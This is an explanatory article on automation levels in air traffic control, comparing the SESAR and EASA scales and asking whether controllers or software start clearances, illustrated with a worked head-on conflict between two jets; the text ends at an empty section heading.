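# Levels of automation in air traffic control and who may start an action

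## What controllers do and what it means to start an action

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from hitting each other and keeps traffic moving in good order. Licensed controllers mostly watch a radar display and tell pilots where and how high to fly. Software draws the radar picture, warns controllers when two flights are on course to come too close, and passes flight data from one desk to the next. Newer tools can also work out how to resolve a conflict, and some experimental ones can send the solution to the cockpit.

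Engineers and regulators grade such tools by "level of automation", a number that shows how much of a task the software does and how much the human does. Europe has two scales, one from the SESAR research programme and one from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). At the lowest levels, software may inform and advise, but a controller must start every action. The practical meaning of that rule depends on what controllers do and which moment counts as the start of an action.

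### Sectors, separation and clearances

A control centre covers a region too large for one person to watch, so it splits the region into sectors, which are blocks of airspace with horizontal and vertical limits. The United States has 22 centres for traffic between airports, according to AVweb's *Air Route Traffic Control*. In a typical US sector, one controller talks to the pilots while a second coordinates with neighbouring sectors and looks at incoming traffic. The number of sectors changes during the day. *A Modern Approach*, by Aerospace Innovations, describes how managers at the Maastricht centre, which handles high-level traffic over part of north-western Europe, open more sectors as demand rises so that each controller has a smaller block to look after.

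The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States and publishes the rules its controllers work by. In the FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*, the radar controller's duties begin with "Ensure separation" and "Initiate control instructions". The second controller also has both duties, and the whole team is responsible for the sector. The FAA wrote this list to divide work among people, so it can't easily be read as a rule about software, but it shows that starting an instruction was a recognised part of the job before anyone proposed giving it to a machine.

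Separation is the minimum distance required between aircraft. For the system that US centres use, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the horizontal minimum at 5 nautical miles below 60,000 feet and 10 miles at or above that altitude, with 3 miles allowed in some lower airspace with good radar coverage. The usual vertical minimum is 1,000 feet, according to FLYING's *Separation Standards*. Aircraft need to meet only one of the two minimums, so two jets may cross directly over each other if they are 1,000 feet apart vertically.

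Controllers keep aircraft apart by issuing clearances. A clearance authorises an aircraft to proceed as stated, for example to climb to a given level. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) allows a pilot to deviate from a clearance only in an emergency or after getting an amended one. But the pilot in command remains the final authority over the aircraft, and must ask for a different clearance if the first would put it in danger. So a second human always comes between a controller's decision and the aircraft's movement, even if software produced the decision.

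Controllers send clearances by voice radio or by data link, which carries text messages between controller and cockpit. *Analysis and prediction of pilot response time to air traffic control clearances* (Wüstenbecker, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps from decision to manoeuvre. The controller decides, issues the clearance and enters it into the computer. The pilot reads it back and then begins the manoeuvre, which appears on the controller's display at the next position update.

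They also measured pilots' response times for about 830,000 clearances from Swedish airspace. On average, 20.5 seconds passed between the clearance and the first sign of a response, and the most common delay was about 11 seconds. These figures are rough because the average leaves out delays above 90 seconds, timing starts when the controller's entry reaches the computer, and the data do not separate voice from data link.

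### Handoffs

When a flight nears the edge of a sector, its controller hands it off to the controller of the next sector. The FAA's *Section 4. Transfer of Radar Identification* describes the steps. The transferring controller offers the aircraft before it reaches the boundary, and from then on needs the receiving controller's approval to change its path, altitude or speed. The receiving controller checks that the radar target matches its label, sets any restrictions needed for safe entry, and accepts. The pilot is normally told to change radio frequency only after this acceptance. In an automated handoff, computers transmit the offer and the acceptance, so the two controllers don't need to speak.

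A handoff and a clearance are both routine, but they carry different risks. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study of automation by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, counted the decision to hand off an aircraft as low-risk because its consequences are easy to predict. The outcome of a clearance is less certain because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. A rule about who starts an action therefore covers some actions that matter much more than others.

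### Planning traffic ahead and separating it now

Some of the work happens long before aircraft come near each other. Flow managers compare the expected traffic with the capacity of each sector and airport, and adjust the traffic or the capacity. In Europe, the Network Manager at EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental aviation organisation, does this in phases. *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) describes a strategic phase that ends a week before the flight, a pre-tactical phase that covers the six days before the day of operations, and a tactical phase on the day itself. In writing about sector control, "tactical" often refers instead to the last few minutes before a conflict.

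Flow managers first try to find more capacity, for example by changing how a centre divides its sectors. If that isn't enough, they hold traffic back, often by giving flights a departure slot, which is a set time to take off. A computer system helps to allocate the slots. A bad slot mostly causes delay, and there is usually time to amend it. An overloaded sector is also a safety problem, but its controllers can still act on it. No later stage of control can correct the sector controllers' own decisions in the same way.

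The two kinds of work overlap when a flow plan affects an aircraft already in the air. In the FAA's airborne reroute function, flow software draws up new routes for particular flights and sends them to the centres' computers. The new routes remain plans until sector controllers carry them out.

### Two jets head-on

Take two jets at the same level, flying straight at each other at 480 knots each, 120 nautical miles apart. A knot is one nautical mile an hour, so they close at 960 knots, or 16 miles a minute. They have 115 miles to cover before the gap shrinks to the 5-mile minimum:

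(120 − 5) ÷ 16 ≈ 7.2 minutes

The aircraft lose separation at 7 minutes 11 seconds and, if nobody acts, meet at 7 minutes 30 seconds. That 19-second gap is shorter than the average delay that Wüstenbecker and colleagues found between a clearance and the first sign of a manoeuvre, so a controller who acts only after separation is lost is probably too late to help.

In those seven minutes, a person or a system must notice that both aircraft are at the same level on opposite tracks. At 120 miles apart, they may be in different sectors and talking to different controllers. The next step is to decide which jet to move and whether to send it up, down or sideways, and to check that the new path is clear of other aircraft. The controller must then transmit the call sign and the new level, listen to the readback, correct it if it is wrong, and enter the change into the computer. If a neighbouring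 controller is handling the other jet, the controller must call them too.

Researchers have measured how long some of these steps take. *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* cites an FAA simulation in which controllers typically took 12 to 18 seconds to go from a conflict alert to a spoken instruction, with the slowest responses near 30 seconds. It also cites recordings in which altitude changes took an average of about 176 seconds from instruction to completion. That average includes climbs and descents of all sizes, so it is probably too long for a change of 1,000 feet. A shorter estimate might allow 30 seconds for the pilot to react and another minute to climb 1,000 feet. The 30 seconds is a deliberately cautious value from older collision-risk models.

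| Time | Gap | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0:00 | 120 miles | The jets are head-on at the same level |
| 4:15 | 52 miles | Last moment for the instruction, if the level change takes 176 seconds |
| 5:41 | 29 miles | Last moment for the instruction, if it takes 90 seconds |
| 7:11 | 5 miles | The jets breach the minimum |
| 7:30 | 0 miles | The jets meet |

The controller therefore has roughly four to five and a half minutes to notice, decide and speak. That is plenty of time for an attentive controller dealing with one pair of aircraft, but less comfortable for one with a full sector and another problem on the far side of the screen. Noticing is also the step with the least evidence because, as Krauth and colleagues point out, operational data do not show when a controller mentally detects a conflict.

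### Which moment is the start

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. With the two jets, acquiring information means collecting their positions, heights and planned routes. Analysing it means projecting the tracks forward and finding that the gap will fall below 5 miles. Selecting an action means deciding, for example, that the eastbound jet should climb. Carrying it out means sending the clearance to the pilot and moving the aircraft to its new level. A conflict alert automates much of the first two functions and none of the last two.

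Initiation is the point between selecting an action and carrying it out when a decision becomes a command, and it is not counted as a fifth function. For the eastbound jet, this is when the controller starts to speak on the frequency or presses the key that sends the message. Until then, anyone can drop the plan without consequence, but once a pilot is acting on it, changing it takes another clearance.

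Starting an action is distinct from proposing, choosing, approving or executing it. Software that displays "climb the eastbound jet" proposes an action, and a controller who prefers the climb to a turn chooses one. Approving means letting a choice made by someone or something else go ahead, while starting means setting it going. Executing covers everything that follows, from the transmission to the climb itself. In ordinary voice control, one person does all of this up to the transmission, so nobody needs separate words for it. With data link, a controller can choose, approve and start an action with a single click on a suggested clearance, which makes it hard to tell how much of the decision was the controller's.

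The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a companion to the 1998 study, describes autonomous automation as needing a person's initiating input only early on, then carrying out many operations in response to its own sensors. A controller who switched on such a tool at the start of a shift would, in a sense, have started everything it did afterwards. If that counted, a rule that only humans may start actions would be meaningless, so the rule has to apply separately to each clearance, handoff or other action.

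### The ten-step scale

The best-known scale for dividing decisions between people and computers is based on the work of Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-authored the four-function model. The National Research Council printed the version below in 1998; it is shown here with the lowest step first. The first two columns are the Council's, and the third follows from them.

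| Step | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no assistance: the human must take all decisions and actions | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of decision/action alternatives | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the selection down to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | No action |
| 5 | Executes that suggestion if the human approves | No action |
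| 6 | Allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | The action goes ahead when the time runs out |
| 7 | Executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human | The action goes ahead |

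Although the levels are numbered, the Council described them as qualitative and relative, and said they were not even meant as an ordinal scale. It applied the ten levels only to making decisions and selecting actions. Gathering and combining information had a separate scale, and carrying out an action was classed as either manual or automated. One tool can therefore have a high level of automation for information and a low level for decisions.

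Steps 4 to 7 matter most for who starts an action. Suppose software detects the two jets at 100 miles and works out a climb for the eastbound one. At step 4, it shows the climb to the controller, who can speak the clearance or send it by data link with a single input. At step 5, it has the climb ready and waits for the controller's approval. The two steps can look identical to the controller, since one press can send the message in either case. According to the Council, the difference is that the controller can still carry out the action by hand at step 4 but not at step 5.

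The break between steps 5 and 6 is much sharper, because from step 6 the clearance goes out if the controller does nothing. If the controller has 30 seconds to veto the climb, the jets close another 8 miles in that time. If the controller is busy elsewhere, the software sends the clearance anyway and the jets pass safely. At step 4 or 5, a busy controller sends nothing and the jets keep closing. But if the software has missed a third aircraft at the new level, the controller's silence blocks a bad clearance at step 4 or 5 and lets it through at step 6. Step 7 removes the veto, so the controller learns of the climb only after the message has gone and can correct it only with a new clearance.

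Human-only initiation clearly permits steps 1 to 4 and forbids steps 6 to 10, but step 5 is arguable. The climb cannot happen without the controller's approval, which is a good reason to say that the controller starts it. But the software found the problem, chose the solution and prompted the controller to approve it, and a person who approves forty such requests an hour may be doing something closer to allowing actions than starting them.

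## The European scales for automated air traffic control

SESAR (Single European Sky ATM Research) is the research programme behind the European Union's plans to modernise air traffic management (ATM), which covers the planning of traffic flows and airspace as well as the work of sector controllers. SESAR uses its automation levels to set out what controllers' tools should do and by when. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, applies its own scale only to systems that contain AI.

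Both scales have changed since 2020. The current SESAR scale no longer specifies who may start an action. This omission matters most at SESAR Level 2, where a controller approves a solution and software carries it out. Level 2 is close to the arguable step 5 of the ten-step scale.

### The 2012 taxonomy: a ladder for each function

The SESAR scale began as a research tool that did not rate automation with a single number. Save and Feuerberg published it in 2012, as part of a SESAR project on how automation should support people at work. They started from the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues had described. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) explains that the ten-step scale dealt mostly with selecting actions, so the project gave each function its own set of levels. The project based these levels partly on theory and partly on a study of 26 automated functions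 in control centres and aircraft.

| Function | Lowest level | Highest level | Levels above the lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | A0, manual | A5, full automation | 5 |
| Analysing information | B0, from working memory | B5, full automation | 5 |
| Selecting an action | C0, human decision-making | C6, fully automatic decision-making | 6 |
| Carrying out the action | D0, manual | D8, full automation | 8 |

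One of the 26 functions was an Airbus addition to TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system. When another aircraft gets dangerously close, TCAS gives the pilots a resolution advisory, an order to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and fly a corrective order by hand. With the Airbus function, the autopilot flies it while the pilots watch, ready to take over.

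Save rated the selection of the action at C4 in both cases because TCAS picks the manoeuvre. The rating for carrying it out rose from D2 in the hand-flown version to D6 in the other. Software can therefore decide on an action that a human then starts, as in the hand-flown version.

On the fourth ladder, the names of the levels change from "support" to "automation" between D4 and D5. In Save and Feuerberg's full definitions, a human starts the sequence of actions at levels up to D4, and the system starts it from D5 onward. If only a human may start a tool's actions, the tool can therefore rank no higher than D4 in the 2012 taxonomy, whatever its levels on the other three ladders.

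The taxonomy also separates starting an action from providing information unprompted. Some conflict detection tools check for conflicts only when a controller asks, for instance before issuing a clearance. Others alert the controller as soon as they find a conflict, and Save placed these higher on the analysis scale. The automatic alerts worked better in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the tools predicted flight paths less accurately, and those used on request produced fewer nuisance alerts. Both kinds comply with human-only initiation because neither sends anything to an aircraft.

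### The 2020 edition: human-only initiation up to Level 2

The European ATM Master Plan is the EU's planning document for modernising air traffic management. Its 2020 edition put the four functions on a single six-level scale. According to the figure that presents the scale, action at the lower levels "can only be initiated by human".

| SESAR level, 2020 edition | What software supports | Who may start an action |
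| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, low automation | Acquiring and analysing information | Only the human |
| 1, decision support | Also selecting actions, for some tasks | Only the human |
| 2, task execution support | Also carrying out actions, for some tasks | Only the human |
| 3, conditional automation | All four functions, for most tasks | Software, for some tasks |
| 4, high automation | All four functions, for all tasks | Software, for most tasks |
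| 5, full automation | Everything, in all conditions, with no human operator | Software |

At SESAR Level 2 (2020), a tool could work out a climb, fill in the data link message, transmit it once the controller gave the command, update the flight plan and monitor whether the aircraft complied. Only the command had to come from the controller. At SESAR Level 3 (2020), software could also start an action itself, which is how Save and Feuerberg had distinguished D5 from D4.

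SESAR Level 3 (2020) would also include both software that initiated only handoffs, which carry little risk, and software that initiated some of the clearances that keep aircraft apart. The wording left unclear whether clicking "accept" on a prompt counts as initiation.

### The 2025 edition: authority in place of initiation

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) defines five levels of automation, from 0 to 4, and drops the old Level 5. For each level, it grades the human operator's authority as full, partial or limited. It names a human role for every level except Level 0.

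| SESAR level, 2025 edition | What software does | What the controller does | Role | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, low automation | Collects, exchanges and analyses data, and prepares information | Takes all decisions and carries them out | None named | Full |
| 1, decision support | Offers several options or a range of workable solutions | Chooses a solution and carries it out | Enhanced decision-maker | Full |
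| 2, resolution support | Proposes the best solution, and carries out the approved one "when due and if safe" | Validates the proposal or comes up with another solution | Director | Full |
| 3, conditional automation | Selects the best solution and carries it out "when due and if safe" | Supervises, and overrides or improves unsuitable decisions | Supervisor | Partial |
| 4, confined automation | Takes all decisions and carries them out silently within a predefined scope | Supervises when the software asks | Safeguarder | Limited |

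At SESAR Levels 0 and 1, software may help the controller carry out an action, so a controller can send a clearance by data link even at Level 0. In the 2020 edition, this kind of support began only at Level 2.

SESAR Level 2 gives the controller one recommended answer instead of the set of options given at Level 1. Save described a related test that compared two versions of an arrival manager, a tool that helps controllers put landing aircraft in order. The first version gave loose advice, such as "G" for an aircraft that needed to gain at least two minutes and "LL" for one that needed to lose six or more. The second gave an exact ground speed and an exact time to begin the descent.

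The exact advice could make the flow of aircraft more orderly if controllers followed it strictly, but terrain and other local constraints often prevented them from doing so. They preferred the loose version because it let them choose how to gain or lose the time. A controller who departed from the exact advice had to bypass the tool altogether. This suggests that the controller's right to substitute another solution at SESAR Level 2 is worth much more if the software can then work with the substitute. The evidence comes from one tool in one difficult piece of airspace, so it doesn't show that single recommendations fail in general.

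At SESAR Level 3, the controller no longer has to approve each solution. The supervisor decides which aircraft or situations to give to the software and can override it, for example because of information the software doesn't have. Although a person decides what to hand over, that decision comes before the individual clearances and doesn't start them, just as switching on a tool at the beginning of a shift wouldn't.

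At SESAR Level 4, the software may act alone only under a set of conditions called the predefined scope. If the controller intervenes at all, operation reverts to SESAR Level 3. The plan describes the limit of the scope in two slightly different ways. In the definition of the level, the software requests supervision when it is outside the scope. In the description of the safeguarder's role, it proposes a return to SESAR Level 3 or lower when it detects a risk of going outside. The second gives the controller more warning, and in a conflict between two jets the extra warning could be most of the time available.

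The five definitions describe who takes decisions, who validates them and who carries them out, but not who starts an action. They omit the 2020 wording about starting actions that separated SESAR Level 2 from SESAR Level 3. The omission makes little difference at the two lowest levels, because a controller who carries out every action presumably starts it too. Software plainly starts actions at SESAR Levels 3 and 4, so it is unclear only at SESAR Level 2 who may start them.

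### Who starts the action at SESAR Level 2?

Suppose software proposes a climb and the controller presses "accept". If the message goes to the cockpit immediately, the controller has approved the climb and can fairly be said to have started it. But the software carries out the action "when due", so the message might go out two minutes later. It also acts only "if safe", which implies a further check that could prevent the message from being sent.

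The controller arguably still starts the delayed action, because it would not happen without the controller's approval and needs no further human input. Similarly, someone who schedules an email for the next morning has sent it in the ordinary sense, even though a computer determines the exact second it leaves.

SESAR Level 2 software differs from an email scheduler because it has to check that the plan is still safe before sending it. That check depends on the traffic at the moment of sending, which the controller could not have seen when pressing "accept". The plan becomes a command only if the software's check allows it. On a strict reading of initiation, the software therefore starts the climb that the controller has authorised.

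SESAR Level 2 always meets the weaker rule that no action goes ahead without human approval. Whether it also meets the stricter rule that only a human may start an action depends on how the manufacturer builds the tool. A tool that sends the message as soon as the controller approves it meets the stricter rule. A tool that stores approved clearances and releases them later meets it only if each release requires a second press from the controller, which would add a prompt to a busy screen.

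The plan's description of the director's role doesn't settle the matter. It gives the human the "final say" and describes the software as doing calculations to support the decision, with no mention of the software carrying anything out. But if software can withhold a clearance the controller has approved, the controller has the final say over what the clearance contains, not over whether it is sent.

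### The head-on jets at each SESAR level

The two jets from the earlier example show what these differences mean in practice. The latest an instruction could be given was 4:15 on the slower estimate of the level change and 5:41 on the faster one. If software detects the conflict at 1:15, when the jets are 100 miles apart, that leaves between 3 minutes and 4 minutes 26 seconds to act.

With SESAR Level 0 tools, the controller's display shows when the gap between the jets will fall below 5 miles. The controller decides that the eastbound jet should climb 1,000 feet, checks for other traffic at the new level, and speaks the clearance or sends it by data link. The jets keep getting closer if the controller does nothing.

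SESAR Level 1 adds a list of workable solutions. The eastbound jet could climb, the westbound jet could descend, or either could turn. The display might instead shade the headings and levels that would keep the aircraft apart. The controller no longer has to invent a solution but must still choose one and issue the clearance. If the controller isn't paying attention, the result is the same as at Level 0.

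A third aircraft helps illustrate SESAR Level 2. It is crossing 1,000 feet above the eastbound jet and will be clear by 3:30. The software proposes the climb, and the controller accepts it at 2:00, when the jets are 88 miles apart. The software then waits until 3:30, when the gap is 64 miles, confirms that the higher level is free, and sends the message to the cockpit. The controller might be dealing with something else by then.

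If the third aircraft has slowed down and is still in the way, the software holds the message back. The controller now has 45 seconds to find another solution on the slower estimate, and 2 minutes 11 seconds on the faster one. The definition of SESAR Level 2 doesn't cover what happens next. A safe design would have to alert the controller at once, because a controller who has accepted a solution has good reason to think the problem is dealt with. Warning the controller as soon as the third aircraft began to slow would be better still.

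At SESAR Level 3, the software chooses the climb and sends it at 3:30 without approval, if the controller has put it in charge of the eastbound jet. The controller can override it. For example, another pilot may have just reported severe turbulence at the higher level by voice, and the software has no record of the call. If the controller notices the planned climb before the message is sent, they only have to cancel it. Afterward, they must send a new clearance and wait for the pilots to react. The definition doesn't require the software to give notice before it acts, so a tool at SESAR Level 3 could correspond either to step 6 of the ten-step scale, which allows time for a veto, or to step 7, which doesn't.

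At SESAR Level 4, the software sends the message in the same way but without notifying the controller, who may never know there was a conflict. Suppose the eastbound crew reply at 4:15 that their aircraft is too heavy to climb. If the predefined scope covers refusals, the software can tell the westbound jet to descend. SESAR's stated aim is for automation to manage both normal and abnormal situations in fully automated phases of flight.

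If the scope doesn't cover refusals, the software prompts the controller to supervise. The jets are 52 miles apart. The controller has 1 minute 26 seconds on the faster estimate and no time on the slower one, and must first find out what the problem is. A controller at SESAR Level 0 would probably already have had a solution in mind, and some idea of the alternatives, when the same refusal arrived.

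### EASA's levels for AI

EASA instead built its scale to decide what a developer should show before putting AI into an aircraft, a control centre or another part of aviation. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency set up an internal AI task force in October 2018, published its first roadmap in February 2020 and issued guidance for Level 1 machine learning in December 2021.

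EASA extended the guidance to Level 2 in a March 2024 concept paper, which also lists the six levels from 1A to 3B. The agency's more recent papers include a Level 0. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes it as "non-decisional information automation".

| EASA AI level | Name or description | Who decides and acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | The system gathers and analyses information, with no direct user contact and no link to decisions |
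| 1A | Human augmentation | The human decides and carries out all actions |
| 1B | Human cognitive assistance in decision and action selection | The human decides with the system's help and carries out all actions |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | The system can select and carry out actions, and the human can override it at any time |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | As at 2A, but the human and the system work together towards a shared goal |
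| 3A | Advanced automation, safeguarded by the human | The system decides and acts, and the human monitors remotely |
| 3B | Advanced automation, non-supervised | The system decides and acts with no end user involved |

EASA Levels 1 and 2 differ in who carries out decisions. The end user implements every action at Level 1, while the system can implement actions at Level 2 under the user's full oversight. EASA Levels 2 and 3 differ in how much authority the system has. EASA describes a partial release of authority to the system at Level 2 and full authority to make and implement decisions at Level 3. The end user remains accountable for the operation at Level 2, and the agency expects to need special provisions on accountability for Level 3.

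These definitions don't mention initiation either. If carrying out an action includes starting it, EASA Level 1 implies that only a human can start one. EASA Level 2 covers a much wider range, because decisions can come from the user or automatically from the system. A tool that sends a clearance when the controller presses "accept" could be at EASA Level 2, and so could one that sends clearances by itself until the controller overrides it. A system's EASA Level 2 classification therefore doesn't show whether a human starts its actions.

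*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a 2026 essay on the latest version of the guidance, distinguishes cooperation from collaboration by their goals. At EASA Level 2A, the system helps the user reach the user's own goal. The essay describes Level 2B as more like teamwork, in which the human and the system also communicate and share an understanding of the situation. A system could cooperate or collaborate in these senses with or without asking for approval each time, so the letters in the level names don't show whether it must ask.

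EASA published that latest version, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026. It completes the technical scope planned in the 2023 roadmap by adding EASA Level 3 and more kinds of AI, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In its announcement, EASA (2026) said that in EASA Level 3 operations the human user may be remotely present or not present at all. The agency took comments until 12 August.

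*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports two kinds of oversight for this level. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate technical system takes over monitoring and is supposed to emulate an attentive human. With delegated oversight, a machine could start an action that only another machine could stop.

The concept papers are non-binding guidance. EASA is writing formal rules separately, and proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

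### Matching the two scales

Planners have tried to match the SESAR and EASA levels at least twice, with different results. In 2020, a European task force paired SESAR Level 1 with EASA Level 1A and SESAR Level 2 with EASA Level 1B. The 2025 Master Plan pairs SESAR Levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with EASA Levels 1A, 1B, 2A, 2B and 3A, respectively. It lists no SESAR counterpart to EASA Level 3B.

| SESAR level | EASA level in the 2020 task force's pairing | EASA level in the 2025 Master Plan |
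| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1A | 1B |
| 2 | 1B | 2A |

Both scales changed between the two pairings. The task force used the 2020 edition, in which a human started every action at SESAR Level 2. EASA Level 2A did not exist yet, because EASA divided its Level 2 into 2A and 2B only later. The task force's pairing placed both of these human-started levels within EASA Level 1, which was convenient for anyone who wanted one line across both scales.

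However, it fits EASA's current wording poorly. SESAR Level 1 (2020) included support for selecting actions, which EASA now lists under Level 1B, not Level 1A. SESAR Level 2 (2020) is harder to place because software could support carrying out some actions, while at EASA Level 1 the user carries out all of them. Pairing it with EASA Level 1B works if "support" meant helping the controller send a clearance, but not if software sent the clearance and did everything after that.

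The 2025 pairing is better for SESAR Levels 1 and 2. Having a controller choose among several options and then issue the clearance closely matches EASA Level 1B. At SESAR Level 2 (2025), software carries out the approved solution, so the level can't belong to EASA Level 1 and fits more naturally in 2A. However, EASA Level 2A does not specify who starts an action. SESAR Level 2 was once defined by human-only initiation but now needs only human approval, and the matching EASA level has changed from assistance to cooperation.

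The SESAR Joint Undertaking and EASA also disagree about authority. SESAR gives the controller full authority at its Level 2, but EASA describes all of its Level 2 as a partial release of authority to the system. These descriptions could both be true if SESAR means authority over the decision and EASA means authority over the whole task. Still, a reader who went by the words alone would think that the controller had given up some authority on EASA's scale and none on SESAR's.

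SESAR Level 4 closely matches EASA Level 3A. Both describe, in almost the same language, a human safeguarding a system that decides and acts. SESAR Level 3 belongs somewhere in EASA Level 2, because the controller supervises and can override the system. Its match with EASA Level 2B is looser, because Level 2B involves collaboration, and a controller who supervises and corrects software is not obviously collaborating with it.

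SESAR Level 0 may now cover two EASA levels. The essay on Proposed Issue 03 explains that EASA Levels 0 and 1 differ only in whether a user deals with the system directly. An AI system that combined radar signals in the background would fit EASA Level 0, and one that presented its analysis on the controller's screen would fit EASA Level 1A. The Master Plan would put both systems at SESAR Level 0, although it pairs that level only with EASA Level 1A.

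The pairs apply only where a tool uses AI to reach its SESAR level. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects ordinary software to be enough for simple tasks, even at high levels of automation. A conventional program that sent clearances on its own within a fixed scope could therefore be at SESAR Level 4 and have no EASA AI level, although it might look the same to the controller as an AI system at EASA Level 3A.

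### The target dates

The Master Plan describes a 2025 baseline in which controllers give most clearances by voice and get only limited help from tools that detect and resolve conflicts. In the airspace between airports, they can send simple clearances by data link, but pilots can't load these directly into the aircraft's systems. Machine learning has a marginal role in work that isn't critical to safety.

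The plan's appendix on automation, published online as the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, sets three targets for ATM in Europe:

| Year | Target | Expected changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | SESAR Level 0 | Gradual introduction of AI, and significant progress in developing platforms for SESAR Level 2 and above |
| 2035 | SESAR Level 2 | More automated support for controllers, including speech recognition, attention guidance and better trajectory prediction |
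| 2045 | SESAR Level 4 in certain phases of flight, with lower levels outside the predefined scope | New platforms for human-machine teaming, with machines exchanging most routine messages |

The targets are for European ATM as a whole, and the roadmap gives no year for reaching SESAR Level 1 or SESAR Level 3. The jump from SESAR Level 0 to SESAR Level 2 in five years looks especially steep, since controllers would go from doing everything themselves to approving solutions that software carries out. The tools listed for 2035 don't quite match SESAR Level 2. Speech recognition, attention guidance and trajectory prediction all help a controller notice and solve conflicts, but none of them sends a clearance, so a centre could install all of these tools and its controllers would still start every action.

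SESAR Level 2 also requires software to be able to communicate with the cockpit, which in practice probably means using data link for far more than today's simple clearances. Better connections between aircraft and the ground are among the plan's priorities for 2035. Under the plan, voice would no longer be the main means of communication by 2045.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects controllers' qualifications to depend on how efficiently they operate a system rather than on their knowledge of particular sectors, which could let them cover wider areas. It wants automation to handle situations, including making and carrying out decisions, at least as well as when a human is involved.

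## The case for letting only humans start actions

By 2035, under the SESAR plan, European software should be carrying out solutions that controllers have approved. In 1998 a panel of the US National Research Council considered a similar division of work and advised against it for uncertain or risky tasks. Its report contains most of the arguments for letting only humans start actions, and some against. Controllers' associations hold a similar position today, and US officials have promised that humans will stay in charge as the FAA introduces AI.

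### What the panel recommended

The panel recommended letting software make most of the choice in tasks that involve little uncertainty or risk. For other tasks, it recommended that software only suggest a preferred option, which is step 4 of the ten-step scale. Designers could exceed that limit if they kept controllers' vigilance, awareness of the traffic, skills, teamwork and communication from declining. They would also have to make sure that controllers could recover from a failure and resolve a conflict after two aircraft had lost separation.

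The panel advised controllers to carry out the action by hand or voice when software narrows the options to a few, and especially when it offers only one. It argued that having to speak the clearance would encourage the controller to review the software's recommendation. The panel described manual action as "operator initiated", so its advice also covered who starts an action.

In the example of the two head-on jets, the software would display "climb the eastbound jet", and the controller would press the transmit key and say the call sign and the new level. Saying the clearance aloud makes the controller deal with each part of it in turn, whereas a controller can press "accept" while believing only in a general way that the message is fine.

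The panel's rule is stricter than human-only initiation in one respect, because the panel also wanted execution to be manual or spoken. The National Research Council classed sending a suggested clearance by data link with a single input as automated execution, so a controller who sends one with a click starts the action but does not meet the panel's rule. A data link message might come closer if the controller had to enter the aircraft and the flight level.

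The panel wanted a similar safeguard in the cockpit. It said that messages affecting control of the aircraft should load into the flight management system, the computer that manages the aircraft's path, only when the pilot actively chooses to load them. The panel worried that computers on the ground and in the air might one day exchange instructions with little human involvement, and that pilots would then probably lose track of their contents.

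### The conflict with SESAR Level 2

SESAR Level 2, as the 2025 Master Plan defines it, combines a single recommended solution with execution by software. The panel advised against this combination for risky tasks. SESAR Level 1 fits the panel's advice much better.

| What the software does | The panel's advice for risky tasks | The 2025 SESAR scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offers a few options | The controller acts by hand or voice | Level 1: the controller chooses and acts |
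| Recommends one option | The controller acts by hand or voice, and here it matters most | Level 2: the controller approves and software acts |
| Selects an option without asking | Avoid, unless the design prevents the harms the panel listed | Levels 3 and 4: software acts |

The delay that SESAR Level 2 allows makes the conflict worse. A controller reviews a spoken clearance while giving it, but a delayed message may go out minutes after the controller reviewed it. The 2020 version of SESAR Level 2, in which the controller still gave the command, was closer to the panel's advice.

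The panel's advice to speak the clearance was based on how people pay attention. Better software does not obviously help with that and, on the panel's account, can make the problem worse. A defender of the SESAR plan could reply that the panel was writing about the software of 1998. Its judgement that learning systems were too immature for operational use is out of date, but the advice to speak the clearance did not depend on that judgement.

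### Why the panel treated handoffs differently

The panel thought software could safely start some low-risk actions, and gave the automatic handoff as its example. If software offers an aircraft to the next sector too early, the aircraft keeps flying the same route at the same level. The receiving controller can decline or query the offer, and the two controllers can sort it out by telephone.

A mistaken clearance changes an aircraft's path and may send it towards another aircraft. The crew can also mishandle a correct clearance, and the software that sent it would then have to respond to the error.

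Controllers can also change their minds about automation. According to the panel, many distrusted automatic handoffs at first but accepted them once they saw how much work the system saved.

The exception makes the panel's position looser than the 2020 SESAR scale, which reserved the start of every action, including handoffs, for humans up to Level 2. The panel would have divided actions by risk, so software could start handoffs while controllers continued to speak clearances. That is easier to defend than a rule covering every action, but someone has to decide how to classify each one. The same clearance to turn an aircraft carries much less risk in an empty sector at 3 a.m. than in the evening rush.

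### What controllers lose when software acts

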